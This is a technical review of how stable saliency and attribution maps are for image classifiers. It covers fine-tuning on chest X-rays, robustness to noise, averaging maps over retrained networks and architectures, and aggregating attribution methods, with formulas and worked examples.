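The eight-architecture benchmark used one fixed set of weights per network. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, instead compared attribution maps of the same images before and after fine-tuning, the stage of training that adapts a general-purpose network's weights to a particular task. Which network looked most stable depended on the attribution method.

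### The experiment

The three networks classify chest X-rays as normal, pneumonia, tuberculosis, COVID-19 or lung opacity. ResNet50V2 is a variant of ResNet-50. DenseNet201 feeds each layer the outputs of the layers before it, and InceptionV3 runs filters of several sizes in parallel and joins the results. All three have 18 to 24 million parameters and started from weights trained on ImageNet.

For the first ten epochs (passes through the training data), Elangovan and Ting trained only the final classification layer, so the networks still used features learned from everyday photographs. For the next ten they trained all the layers. They compared the maps from epoch 8 with those from epoch 19, when every network had an AUC of at least 0.995. (AUC measures how well a network's scores separate a class from the rest; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

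An attribution map may change simply because the network has corrected a mistake. The comparison therefore includes only the 2,430 of 3,354 test images that all three networks classified correctly at both epochs.

### LayerCAM, Grad-CAM++ and overlap

Both attribution methods in the study combine the feature maps $A^k$ of a late layer, using the gradient $g^k_{ij}$ of the class score at each position. Grad-CAM++ gives a whole feature map one weight, $w_k$, the sum of its positive gradients with coefficients $\alpha$. LayerCAM gives every position its own weight:

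$$L^{\text{Layer}}_{ij}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}(g^k_{ij})\,A^k_{ij}\Big),\qquad L^{++}_{ij}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues designed LayerCAM to get usable maps from earlier, finer layers as well as the last one. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) argues that a single weight per feature map discards information about where in the map the relevance lies.

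To compare two maps, Elangovan and Ting rescaled each to run from 0 to 1 and marked the positions with values above 0.2. The overlap, or IoU (intersection over union), is the number of positions marked in both maps divided by the number marked in at least one.

Suppose a layer has a single feature map with four positions and activations $(4,4,2,0)$. The gradients are $(1,0,1,0)$ before fine-tuning and $(1,1,0,0)$ after. LayerCAM gives $(4,0,2,0)$ before and $(4,4,0,0)$ after. After rescaling, positions 1 and 3 pass the threshold in the first map and positions 1 and 2 in the second, so the overlap is 1/3. Grad-CAM++ multiplies the whole feature map by one number, which the rescaling removes, so it gives $(1,1,0.5,0)$ both times and the overlap is 1.

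Conversely, if fine-tuning raises a feature map's gradient only where the feature is inactive, the LayerCAM map stays the same, but Grad-CAM++ gives the feature more weight everywhere.

### The reversal

InceptionV3 has the highest overlap under LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 has the highest under Grad-CAM++. ResNet50V2 has the lowest overlap under both. The table also gives the correlation between the values of the two maps, which Elangovan and Ting treat as a secondary measure. All the figures are averages that give rare diseases more weight.

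| Network | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |

Elangovan and Ting conclude that stability is a property of the network and the attribution method together. They compare claiming "stable explanations" without naming the method to claiming statistical significance without naming the test. They want papers to report at least two methods with different mathematical foundations, and regulatory submissions to name the method a medical device uses.

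The paper suggests that DenseNet201 changes little between methods because its dense connections encourage layers to reuse features. InceptionV3's parallel pathways may update semi-independently, and ResNet50V2's shortcuts may let features reorganise more freely. The paper presents these explanations as hypotheses to test.

### Objections and replies

Elangovan and Ting consider the objection that a single method is enough if it suits the network and the task. They reply that there is no agreed way to match methods to networks, and that InceptionV3's high overlap under LayerCAM did not carry over to Grad-CAM++. Another objection is that changing maps don't matter while the predictions stay accurate. They answer that clinicians need explanations they can trust, and that maps which highlight different anatomy for the same disease undermine that trust.

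The third objection is that attribution methods measure different things, so disagreement is expected and informative. The researchers partly accept this, but say it strengthens the case for reporting several methods. They are wary of aggregation because, when a network is stable under LayerCAM but not under Grad-CAM++, a combined score does not settle which result should govern the network's use. They would rather choose an architecture whose stability depends little on the method, and they recommend DenseNet201. They leave to future work whether such architectures also produce better aggregates.

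### How firm is the reversal?

InceptionV3's lead under LayerCAM depends on how the averages weight tuberculosis. That class has only 141 test images before the filter but carries 53 per cent of the weight. In the published per-class results, it contributes 0.083 to a lead of 0.078, while the other four classes together slightly favour DenseNet201. Without class weights, the lead shrinks to 0.019, an effect that Elangovan and Ting label negligible. Within classes, the order of these two networks reverses only for pneumonia.

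The difference between methods is better supported than the reversal. Without class weights, InceptionV3's overlap is 0.161 lower under Grad-CAM++ than under LayerCAM, while DenseNet201's is 0.015 lower.

The class weights also affect the recommendation. Elangovan and Ting propose scoring each architecture by its mean overlap across methods minus the variance. With the class-weighted overlaps in the table, InceptionV3 scores 0.706 and DenseNet201 scores 0.694, so the score favours InceptionV3, the network they warn against. Their published scores, 0.675 for InceptionV3 and 0.736 for DenseNet201, appear to come from averages without class weights.

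Overlap at a single threshold is a crude measure because it counts a position's drop from 0.21 to 0.19 but ignores a drop from 1.0 to 0.21. Two unrelated marked areas that each cover 87 per cent of the grid would also have an overlap of about 0.77, simply because they are large. The correlations rank the networks very differently, with ResNet50V2 the most stable under both methods. InceptionV3 and DenseNet201 still swap places, but in the opposite direction.

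The two methods are also closely related. Lerma and Lucas found $\alpha$ to be nearly constant in practice, so Grad-CAM++ differs from LayerCAM mostly in pooling the positive gradients of each feature map. In the standard InceptionV3, the layer used here feeds directly into an average over all positions, so every position in a feature map has the same gradient. LayerCAM then also gives each feature map a single weight, and the two methods differ only in $\alpha$. Their maps should be almost identical, yet InceptionV3 shows one of the largest gaps.

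A non-standard final stage or the treatment of negative gradients could explain this. The original LayerCAM discards negative gradients, but Elangovan and Ting mention a ReLU only on the finished map. This detail can matter, since *Grad-CAM++* (2017) reported that its maps did worse than Grad-CAM's when they included negative gradients. If negative gradients are the cause here, the gap is weak evidence about parallel pathways.

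Fine-tuning may also rightly change what a network relies on. At epoch 8 the networks still used features learned from photographs, and training on X-rays would probably change those features. Low overlap could therefore mean that the method is unstable or that the network really changed. Measuring how faithful each map is to its own network would help tell these apart. *EvoXplain* (2025), which measures how explanations vary across retraining, likewise does not try to decide which explanation is correct. Each architecture was trained only once, so it is unclear whether a second DenseNet201 would behave like the first.

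### Measuring stability where the prediction is unchanged

The filter on correct predictions is a strength of the design. If noise changes a prediction from "pneumonia" to "normal", the new map explains the score of a different class and should look different. Including such pairs would mix the classifier's instability with the map's.

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, apply this rule to altered images. They compare two maps only if the network's top class stays the same, and they report how many pairs pass. Their alterations are a 15-degree rotation, a shift of 20 pixels, a 50 per cent increase in brightness, random noise and strong JPEG compression. The stability score is the mean of three measures, each with a maximum of 1:

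- structural similarity (SSIM), which compares local patterns in the two maps;
- the rank correlation of all the values, rescaled to run from 0 to 1;
- the overlap between the 100 highest values in each map.

Grad-CAM was the most stable of the four methods tested in all twelve combinations of four networks and three photograph datasets. On ImageNet, its stability averaged 0.72, against 0.46 for Integrated Gradients, 0.43 for GradientSHAP and 0.33 for LIME.

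Part of this lead comes from resolution. Grad-CAM's map starts as a coarse grid, 7×7 in ResNet-50, and Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest that this absorbs local changes. Unlike Tětková and Hansen, they also compare the maps of rotated images without rotating them back. This lowers the stability score of a detailed map that correctly follows the object more than that of a blurred one. They also point out that stability doesn't show that Grad-CAM is right.

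The choice of method mattered more than the choice of network. Grad-CAM led Integrated Gradients by 0.18 to 0.27, depending on the dataset, while the largest difference between networks for Integrated Gradients was 0.09. On this evidence, choosing DenseNet for its stable maps would improve stability less than changing the attribution method. In the X-ray study, the choice of network mattered more. The networks differed by up to 0.31 in overlap under one method, while the methods differed by at most 0.14 on one network. But that study compared two similar methods and changed the weights, so the results don't directly conflict.

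The number of image pairs behind these scores is unclear. The paper gives an average pass rate of 63 per cent for ImageNet, but its breakdown by alteration implies that no dataset could exceed 41 per cent. Pass rates are low on the other two datasets partly because the networks had not been trained on them. The often very high rate of changed predictions on those datasets is not informative about ordinary classifiers.

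An unchanged top class is also a weak condition, since the probability of that class could fall from 0.99 to 0.55 and the pair would still pass. *Beyond Accuracy* (Kanamugire and Djoumessi, 2026) tested networks that classify blood cell images as healthy or infected with malaria. When the images were corrupted, confidence fell before accuracy did. The rank correlation between clean and corrupted Grad-CAM maps followed confidence, staying above 0.9 under mild corruption and then declining.

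Elangovan and Ting could have made the test stricter by also limiting the change in the score, or by dividing the change in the map by the change in the prediction, but they did neither. Between the two epochs, InceptionV3's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.767 to 0.965, while DenseNet201's rose only from 0.935 to 0.941. InceptionV3 probably also became more confident on images it had already classified correctly, which might have changed its maps.

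### Eight medical networks under noise

*Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, a study from the University of Genoa and Ca' Foscari University of Venice, tests less closely related methods. Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues fine-tuned four convolutional networks and four transformers on skin photographs, retinal scans and children's chest X-rays. They applied natural corruptions, such as reduced contrast, and adversarial noise to the images. The adversarial search changes each pixel by at most 2/255 of its range to lower the attribution of the pixels that originally ranked highest. It accepts only images whose predicted class stays the same.

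The table shows the SSIM between original and altered maps for the convolutional networks on skin photographs. Higher values mean more robust maps.

| Network | Reduced contrast, Grad-CAM++ | Reduced contrast, SmoothGrad | Adversarial noise, Grad-CAM++ | Adversarial noise, SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| VGG16 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.84 |
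| ConvNeXt | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.23 | 0.81 |

Under reduced contrast, ConvNeXt is the least robust network with Grad-CAM++ and the most robust with SmoothGrad. Accuracy fell by at most one percentage point, so changed predictions are unlikely to explain the reversal. The adversarial test, which rules out changed predictions, gives almost the same reversal. The reversal supports Elangovan and Ting's general claim more strongly than their own ranking does, although the adversarial results are based on 100 images per method and a separate attack on each method.

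Repetto and colleagues also compared the maps after averaging neighbouring pixels. Most of the reversal disappears on that measure, with ResNet50 and DenseNet121 the most robust to reduced contrast under both methods.

The natural-noise tests included images whose predicted class changed, which is a problem for stronger corruptions. On the chest X-rays with reduced contrast, ResNet50's accuracy was 0.94 and the SSIM of its Grad-CAM maps was 0.87. With speckle noise, accuracy was 0.64 and SSIM was 0.55. Some of the difference in SSIM may come from comparing maps that explain different classes.

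Grad-CAM's high stability in the April 2026 study does not extend to adversarial noise. On the chest X-rays, its SSIM under attack was between 0.33 and 0.65 on the four convolutional networks. SmoothGrad, which the April study did not include, scored higher on all four.

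## One attribution method averaged over many networks

Elangovan and Ting trained each of their X-ray architectures once, so they could not tell how much of a map came from randomness in training. Two earlier experiments kept the attribution method fixed and varied the network. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 copies of one network from different random starts. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Model Consensus of Explanations and Beyond for Image Classification Models*, collected more than 80 classifiers with different designs. Both teams averaged each image's maps across networks, and the averages looked cleaner than single maps. But an average over networks describes the features that trained networks tend to use, and the one network a hospital uses may rely on others.

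### Thirty copies of one network

Woerl and colleagues trained copies of ResNet-18 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, varying only the random starting weights and the order of the training images. The copies had similar accuracies, between 87.4 and 89.1 per cent, but their gradient maps differed a great deal. On a picture of a golf ball, single networks highlighted areas that hardly overlapped with those in the average map.

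The team chose such pictures for their variability, so the size of the effect has to come from a measure over many images. Let $\mu$ be the mean of the maps that the copies give for one image, and let $\sigma$ be the map of standard deviations, pixel by pixel. The signal-to-noise ratio is

$$\mathrm{SNR}=\frac{\|\mu\|}{\|\sigma\|},\qquad \|v\|=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i v_i^2}.$$

For input gradients, the signal-to-noise ratio was between 0.44 and 0.59 across three architectures and two datasets, Imagenette and CIFAR-10. Even at 0.59, the noise is 70 per cent larger than the signal. The ratio was no higher for images that the networks classified well, and it tended to be lower for deeper networks.

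These ratios slightly overstate how consistent the maps are, because even 30 maps of pure noise would have a ratio of about $1/\sqrt{30}=0.18$. A ratio of 0.59 is well above that, but the lowest value in the study, 0.25 for SHAP (a family of Shapley value estimators) on the 19-layer network VGG19, is not far above it.

### How fast the noise averages out

If the training runs are independent, the signal stays the same when one averages the maps of $n$ networks, while the standard deviation of the noise falls by a factor of $\sqrt n$. Therefore

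$$\mathrm{SNR}_n=\sqrt{n}\;\mathrm{SNR}_1 .$$

A signal-to-noise ratio of 0.59 rises to about 1 with three networks, 1.9 with 10, and 3.2 with 30. The table applies the rule to the published ratios for ResNet-18 on Imagenette. DeepLIFT compares a network's activations with those for a baseline image.

| Method | One network (measured) | 10 networks (calculated) | 30 networks (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
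| SHAP | 0.39 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Input gradient | 0.59 | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.65 | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.68 | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.70 | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 3.2 | 5.5 |
| Grad-CAM, earlier layer | 1.17 | 3.7 | 6.4 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 2.36 | 7.5 | 12.9 |

The rule also fits the team's observation that the norm of the average map dropped quickly and then levelled off as they added networks, as happens when independent noise cancels and a common part remains. For a ratio of 0.59, the norm of a single map should be about twice that of the signal it contains, and the norm of an average of ten maps should be only 13 per cent larger than that of the signal.

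SmoothGrad does little against this kind of noise. Woerl and colleagues applied it on top of Integrated Gradients, and the ratio fell slightly for all three architectures on Imagenette but rose slightly on CIFAR-10. The method smooths the function one network has learned, but it can't show what a second network would have learned. The comparison is rough because the SmoothGrad and LIME figures come from 50 images each.

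Only Grad-CAM reached a ratio above 1 on any network. By the square-root rule, one Grad-CAM map from the last layer is as steady as the average of 16 gradient maps. This overstates Grad-CAM's advantage, because its standard maps have no negative values and so can't average to zero through cancellation. Maps filled with random numbers between 0 and 1 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.29 at every pixel, which gives a ratio of 1.7 without any information about the image. Gradients have both positive and negative values, so their ratio isn't inflated in this way. Woerl and colleagues also checked their ranking with structural similarity on four images and found a similar order, with LIME somewhat worse.

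A high ratio does not make a map correct either. Guided Backpropagation, whose maps barely depend on the weights, would probably do very well on this measure. The team concluded that SHAP, by contrast, may score badly because it is specific to the features each network uses, which would make it a good method for explaining a single network.

### Which random choices matter

Woerl and colleagues trained another set of ResNet-18 networks that all began from the same weights, to separate the effect of the starting weights from that of the order of the training images. The ratio rose from 0.694 to 0.830, but the maps still differed in the location of the important features.

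A shared start affects every copy in the same way, so its effect moves from the noise into the signal. This makes it possible to estimate how much the start contributes. With the squared norm of the signal set to 1, the total noise variance is $1/0.694^2=2.08$. If a part $v$ of it comes from the start, then fixing the start should give

$$\frac{1+v}{2.08-v}=0.830^2,$$

so $v$ is about 0.25, or 12 per cent of the variance. Most of the variation would then come from the rest of the training process, despite the word "initialization" in the paper's title. The estimate is fragile. ResNet-18 on Imagenette had a ratio of 0.59 in the main experiment and 0.79 when the team switched to a slower training procedure, and that gap is larger than the one produced by fixing the start.

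A larger experiment from September 2026 supports the same conclusion for images. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) varied one source of randomness at a time and trained 100 networks for each. The sources were the starting weights, the order of the data and dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. They measured stability as the overlap between the highest-ranked features in two networks' maps, for gradients, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and LRP.

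On tabular data, such as acoustic measurements of spoken letters, different starting weights generally changed the maps most. The effects of the three sources of variation differed much less on CIFAR-10 and on small pictures of clothing. Apicella and colleagues could not tell whether the data or the architecture caused this contrast, because they used simple networks with two hidden layers for the tabular data and ResNet-20s for the images. At least for image classifiers, fixing the starting weights to save computation is unlikely to be an adequate substitute for averaging.

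Their results also complicate averaging maps, because up to about half of the CIFAR-10 test images received different predictions from at least two networks of nearly equal accuracy. Such disagreements become more common as more networks are compared, but even a small set will sometimes disagree on the class. The average then depends on whether each map explains its network's own prediction or a class chosen in advance. Apicella and colleagues compared maps only between networks that predicted the same class.

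### A consensus of more than 80 classifiers

Retraining leaves the architecture unchanged, so whatever a ResNet-18 does because it is a ResNet-18 survives in the average. Woerl and colleagues would have liked to average over architectures too, but saw no principled way to decide which ones to include. Li and colleagues took what was publicly available, 81 networks for ImageNet and 85 for a dataset of 200 bird species. Their procedure has three steps:

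1. Form a committee of $m$ trained networks.
2. For each image, compute a map $L_j$ from every network $j$ with the same attribution method, and combine the maps into a consensus $c$.
3. Score each network by how similar its map is to the consensus, and average the scores over all images.

Li and colleagues ran the procedure once with LIME and once with SmoothGrad. For region or pixel $k$, the consensus is

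$$c_k^{\text{LIME}}=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\frac{L_{jk}^2}{\|L_j\|},\qquad
c_k^{\text{SG}}=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\frac{L_{jk}-\min L_j}{\max L_j-\min L_j}.$$

The SmoothGrad formula rescales every map to run from 0 to 1 and takes the plain mean. The LIME formula squares the scores, so a region that counts strongly against the class raises the consensus as much as one that counts just as strongly for it. The LIME formula also only partly removes differences in scale between networks, so doubling all of a network's LIME scores doubles its contribution to the consensus.

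For the third step, the team used the cosine of the angle between the two maps for LIME and a function that decays with their distance for SmoothGrad.

Networks closer to the consensus were usually more accurate. On ImageNet, the correlation between consensus score and accuracy was 0.81 with LIME and 0.78 with SmoothGrad. On the bird dataset, it was 0.91 with LIME and 0.88 with SmoothGrad. Smaller committees for cars, flowers and food gave correlations between 0.88 and 0.95.

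Much of this correlation comes from the gap between weak and strong networks. AlexNet, an early convolutional network, has an ImageNet accuracy of 57.5 per cent and a LIME consensus score of 0.59. The relationship weakens among better networks, and Li and colleagues report that the positive correlation disappears within the ResNet family. ResNet-18 scores 0.82 at 71.5 per cent accuracy, while a 200-layer ResNet scores 0.79 at 79.3 per cent. A low score may therefore indicate a poor classifier, but the score is little help in choosing between two good ones.

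The team also tested whether the scores depend on which networks are in the committee. They built 20 committees, each with the same 16 ResNets plus 10 to 20 networks drawn at random from the others, and scored the ResNets against each committee's consensus. These scores had a mean correlation of 0.96 with those from the full committee. But the 16 ResNets made up between 44 and 62 per cent of every committee, so their scores were bound to agree to some extent. Committees with no networks in common would have been a harder test.

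### Does a match with bird outlines show correctness?

The bird dataset includes the exact outline of the bird in each picture. Li and colleagues ranked the pixels by attribution and computed the average precision, which reaches 1 when every pixel of the bird ranks above every pixel of the background. With LIME, single networks scored from 0.34, for AlexNet, to 0.64. The consensus scored higher than all 85 networks with both LIME and SmoothGrad.

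An average can match the outline better without describing any network better. Suppose two networks classify a four-pixel image in which pixels 1 to 3 show a bird and pixel 4 is background:

$$f_A(x)=3x_1+2x_2,\qquad f_B(x)=3x_1+2x_3 .$$

If pixels 2 and 3 always have the same value in the data, the two networks give the same score to every image. Their gradient maps are $(3,2,0,0)$ and $(3,0,2,0)$, and each gives one bird pixel the same value as the background. The average, $(3,1,1,0)$, ranks all three bird pixels above the background and gets a perfect score, even though neither network uses all three.

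The test can also give a correct map a lower score. If most networks recognised gulls partly by the sea behind them, a faithful consensus would highlight the sea and match the gull's outline less well. Li and colleagues note that their datasets have one main object per picture, and in an example with several objects the consensus did not always match the outlines.

The outlines do provide some evidence. Across the 85 networks, the match between LIME maps and outlines had a correlation of 0.93 with accuracy, which would be surprising if the maps were unrelated to what the networks had learned. It is reasonable to conclude that bird classifiers mostly use the birds in the images, and that the consensus highlights them. Faithfulness tests are still needed to check whether a map is right about a given network.

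The team's comparison with human judgement has a similar weakness. They showed people LIME or SmoothGrad maps from two of five networks and asked which map better revealed the model's reasoning. The answers ranked the networks in the same order as the consensus score. But the participants had no independent knowledge of how the models reasoned, so they may have preferred maps that covered the object.

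### Explaining the data or explaining the model

Woerl and colleagues explain the purpose of their average with the example of a researcher who trains a classifier to predict the course of a cancer from tissue images and wants to know which features of the tissue matter. The researcher uses the classifier only as a tool for studying the tissue, so if a second training run highlights different cells, the difference is noise. But that difference is part of the explanation when someone wants to know why the deployed classifier gave a particular patient a bad prognosis.

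*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) drew this distinction in a dispute over Shapley values. Computing these values requires deciding what a model outputs when some features are unknown. The interventional rule fills in the unknown features without regard to the known ones. The observational rule fills in values that usually occur with the known ones, so a feature can get credit only because it correlates with others. For a mortality model that did not take body mass index as an input, the observational rule still gave the index some credit.

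Each rule did better on one of the two tasks. In the first, Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict loan defaults and let hypothetical applicants set their highest-ranked features to the average value. The predicted risk fell much faster when applicants followed the interventional ranking, because that ranking includes only features the model uses. In the second task, 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated response to a drug. A sparse linear model tended to use only one gene from each correlated group. The observational ranking, which shares credit within a group, recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional ranking did.

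Averaging over networks shares credit in a similar way. In the example above, the average $(3,1,1,0)$ correctly indicates that pixels 2 and 3 carry the same evidence about the bird. But it is wrong about network A, where blacking out pixel 2 lowers the score by 2, not 1, and blacking out pixel 3 does nothing. Training more networks doesn't help, because the average stays at $(3,1,1,0)$ if half of them use pixel 2 and the other half use pixel 3.

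For real networks, the gap between a network's own gradient map and the average over very many copies can be large. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.59, the typical distance between them is $\|\sigma\|$, or 1.7 times the norm of the average. The typical distance from the network's own map to a blank map of zeros is only a little greater, about 2.0 times that norm. A single network's gradient is exactly that network's slope, so the "noise" that averaging removes is real information about the network.

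The conflict disappears if all the networks are in service together. Suppose a system averages the class scores of $n$ networks. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so for one agreed class

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\Big(\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n f_j(x)\Big)=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n\frac{\partial f_j(x)}{\partial x},$$

and the averaged map is exactly the gradient map of the system. The same holds for Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and occlusion, provided that nobody rescales the maps first. It doesn't hold for the consensus of Li and colleagues, which rescales or squares them. *Aligned explanations in neural networks* (2026) studies networks that build their predictions directly from their maps, and there too averaging an ensemble largely evened out the errors of individual networks.

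As a safeguard in other cases, Apicella and colleagues suggest publishing an averaged map with the standard deviation at each pixel, or with how often each pixel ranks near the top. In the example, the standard deviations are $(0,1,1,0)$. A reader would see that every network relies on pixel 1, but that pixels 2 and 3 need to be checked in the particular network being explained.

### Do different architectures converge?

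Averaging attributions over architectures describes the data only if the biases specific to each architecture cancel out. In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) found reason to doubt this. They used six pretrained networks to predict how authentic people find AI-generated pictures. They kept each network's learned features fixed and trained only a small add-on that turned those features into a rating. They trained it ten times per architecture, with different random seeds and data splits.

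The Grad-CAM maps of the ten versions of each architecture had mean correlations between 0.78 and 0.99. The researchers then averaged each architecture's ten maps and compared the averages between architectures. Agreement was low to moderate with Grad-CAM, varying widely between images, and low overall with LIME. A third method, occlusion with patches of several sizes, gave correlations near zero for most pairs, though that comparison used only one version of each architecture.

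The high agreement within architectures is partly due to the design, since all ten versions used the same fixed features. Sharing features also limits how far the square-root rule holds. If the noise in any two maps has a correlation of $\rho$, averaging can't raise the signal-to-noise ratio above $\mathrm{SNR}_1/\sqrt{\rho}$. With a starting ratio of 0.59 and a correlation of 0.2, the limit is 1.3 for any number of networks. Add-ons that use the same fixed features take little compute to train, but averaging their maps doesn't remove the peculiarities that come from those features.

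The architectures agreed weakly in part because they predicted authenticity in different ways, and averaging should not hide this. The two VGG networks relied almost entirely on image quality, while the other four also picked up something specific to authenticity. A consensus of all six would mix the two approaches. Bird classifiers may well have more in common, because naming a bird is a less vague task than judging a picture's authenticity. But the committee of Li and colleagues contains 16 ResNets and only one AlexNet, so its consensus reflects which designs were popular as well as which features are useful.

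Coarser summaries may be more stable under retraining than individual attribution maps. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) correlates region scores between networks to find shortcuts. These correlations were stable across random seeds for ResNet-50 and InceptionV3, although attribution maps can vary with the seed.

### What the averaging costs

Most of the computing time needed to average over networks goes to training them. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in the journal version of their paper, report that fine-tuning each bird classifier takes about an hour on one graphics processor. For each trained network, LIME then takes around 15 seconds per image and SmoothGrad around 3. They suggest using 15 networks, whose average matches the outlines nearly as well as the average of all 85, and think five may be enough. Fifteen networks would take about 15 hours to train, and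 LIME would then take nearly four minutes per image. Averaging several methods on one network avoids this extra training.

Training from scratch on a large dataset takes far longer. In *On the Trade-Off between Stability and Fidelity of Gaussian-Smoothed Saliency Maps*, Ye and Farnia (2024) needed up to 12 hours on four processors to train one network on half a million ImageNet pictures. At that rate, 30 networks would take up to 15 days. The attribution method can also be slow. Re Depaolini and Hasson used the same kind of occlusion to explain an ensemble of 60 networks, which takes about nine million network passes and several hours for each picture. LIME was faster, but its maps had a correlation of only 0.5 to 0.6 with the occlusion maps.

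Ye and Farnia proposed SmoothGrad on a single network as an alternative that takes less compute than averaging over many networks. They proved that stronger smoothing lowers an upper bound on how much the map depends on the training data, but raises an upper bound on the map's distance from the unsmoothed gradient. To test this, they trained two ResNet-50 networks on separate halves of ImageNet and compared the maps. Smoothing raised the structural similarity of the gradient maps from 0.16 to 0.23 and the overlap of their 500 highest-ranked pixels from 0.06 to 0.12. The improvement also held for most pairs of different architectures.

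The smoothed maps still disagreed about most of the top pixels, so one smoothed map cannot replace an average over many networks for studying the data. Ye and Farnia recommend less smoothing for finding out why a network made a mistake, because the map should then stay close to that network's own gradient.

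## Five attribution methods averaged on five ImageNet networks

An average over many networks can be wrong about the one network in use. Averaging several attribution methods on a single network avoids this problem because every map explains the same decision. An early study, *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* (Rieger and Hansen, 2019; revised 2020), averaged five methods (Saliency, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM) on each of five ImageNet classifiers (Inception, Xception, VGG19, ResNet50 and ResNet101).

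They supported the idea with a short proof and an experiment. Both compare the average map with its members, but the proof uses their errors and the experiment uses their region-removal scores, so the proof doesn't explain the experimental result. The proof also guarantees less than it first appears to.

### AGG-Mean and AGG-Var

The simpler procedure, AGG-Mean, has three steps:

1. Compute a map of the image with each of the $J$ methods and set negative scores to zero.
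2. Divide each map by its total, so that its scores add up to one.
3. Average the maps pixel by pixel.

The second step puts the methods on a common scale and gives each the same total attribution, which Rieger and Hansen say reflects their assumption that all the methods are equally good. They dropped negative scores to compare signed methods with unsigned ones, and found this made a negligible difference to the results.

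AGG-Var also takes account of disagreement. It divides the average $\bar E_i$ at pixel $i$ by the standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of the methods' scores there, plus a constant $\epsilon$:

$$V_i=\frac{\bar E_i}{\sigma_i+\epsilon}.$$

Without the constant, a pixel on which the methods agreed almost exactly would get an enormous score. The constant also determines how much disagreement lowers a score. Rieger and Hansen tried 1, 10 and 100 times the mean standard deviation over the whole dataset and settled on 10. In units of that mean, the divisor is then 10 for a pixel with no disagreement and 12 for a pixel with twice the mean disagreement, so disagreement lowers the second pixel's score by about 17 per cent. With a constant equal to the mean, the reduction would be 67 per cent.

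This may explain why the two procedures score almost the same in the experiments. However, a pixel with ten times the mean disagreement loses half its score to the penalty. Such pixels probably lie where some methods have strong peaks, and they may still rank high.

### What the error identity guarantees

Suppose that each image has a true map $\hat E$, and measure the error of a map by its squared distance from $\hat E$. The difference between member $E_j$ and the truth splits into two parts:

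$$E_j-\hat E=(E_j-\bar E)+(\bar E-\hat E).$$

Squaring this and averaging over the members gives two squared terms and a cross term. The cross term is zero because the members' deviations from their own mean add up to zero. This leaves

$$\underbrace{\frac1J\sum_j\|E_j-\hat E\|^2}_{\text{average member error}}=\underbrace{\|\bar E-\hat E\|^2}_{\text{error of the aggregate}}+\underbrace{\frac1J\sum_j\|E_j-\bar E\|^2}_{\text{spread of the members}} .$$

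The spread is never negative, so the aggregate's error is at most the average error of its members. Krogh and Vedelsby proved the same identity for regression models in 1994. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) warn in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* that people often wrongly cite it as the reason all ensembles work, although it holds only for squared error and a plain average.

The table applies the identity to an image with three pixels whose true map is $(0.6,0.3,0.1)$.

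| Members | Member errors | Spread | Average map | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 0.08 and 0.08 | 0.06 | (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.02 |
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 0 and 0.08 | 0.02 | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.02 |
| (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) twice | 0.08 and 0.08 | 0 | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.08 |

In the first row, the members err in different directions, and averaging them removes three quarters of the error. In the second, one member is already the true map, so the averaged map is less accurate than that member, although its error is still below the members' mean error of 0.04. Averaging two identical members does not reduce the error. The identity therefore guarantees that the averaged map has a lower error than the members' mean error if the members differ, but not that it improves on the best member.

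For two members, it also gives the exact condition for beating the best. If their errors are $e_1\le e_2$ and the squared distance between them is $D$, the average has an error of $\tfrac12(e_1+e_2)-\tfrac14D$. This is below $e_1$ only if

$$e_2-e_1<\tfrac12D .$$

A weaker member helps only if it is different enough to make up for its larger error. In the first row, the errors are equal and $D$ is 0.24, so the condition is met. In the second row, the condition is not met because the errors differ by 0.08, which is more than half of $D$ (0.04).

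This condition can't be checked for real maps because their errors are unknown. $D$ can be measured, but it doesn't indicate quality, because the derivation doesn't assume that $\hat E$ is the true map. Averaging therefore brings the maps closer to any target, including a wrong one. For example, if $(0,0,1)$, which is badly wrong, replaces the true map in the first row, the members' average squared distance from it is 1.10 and the aggregate's is 1.04, so the gain is again 0.06.

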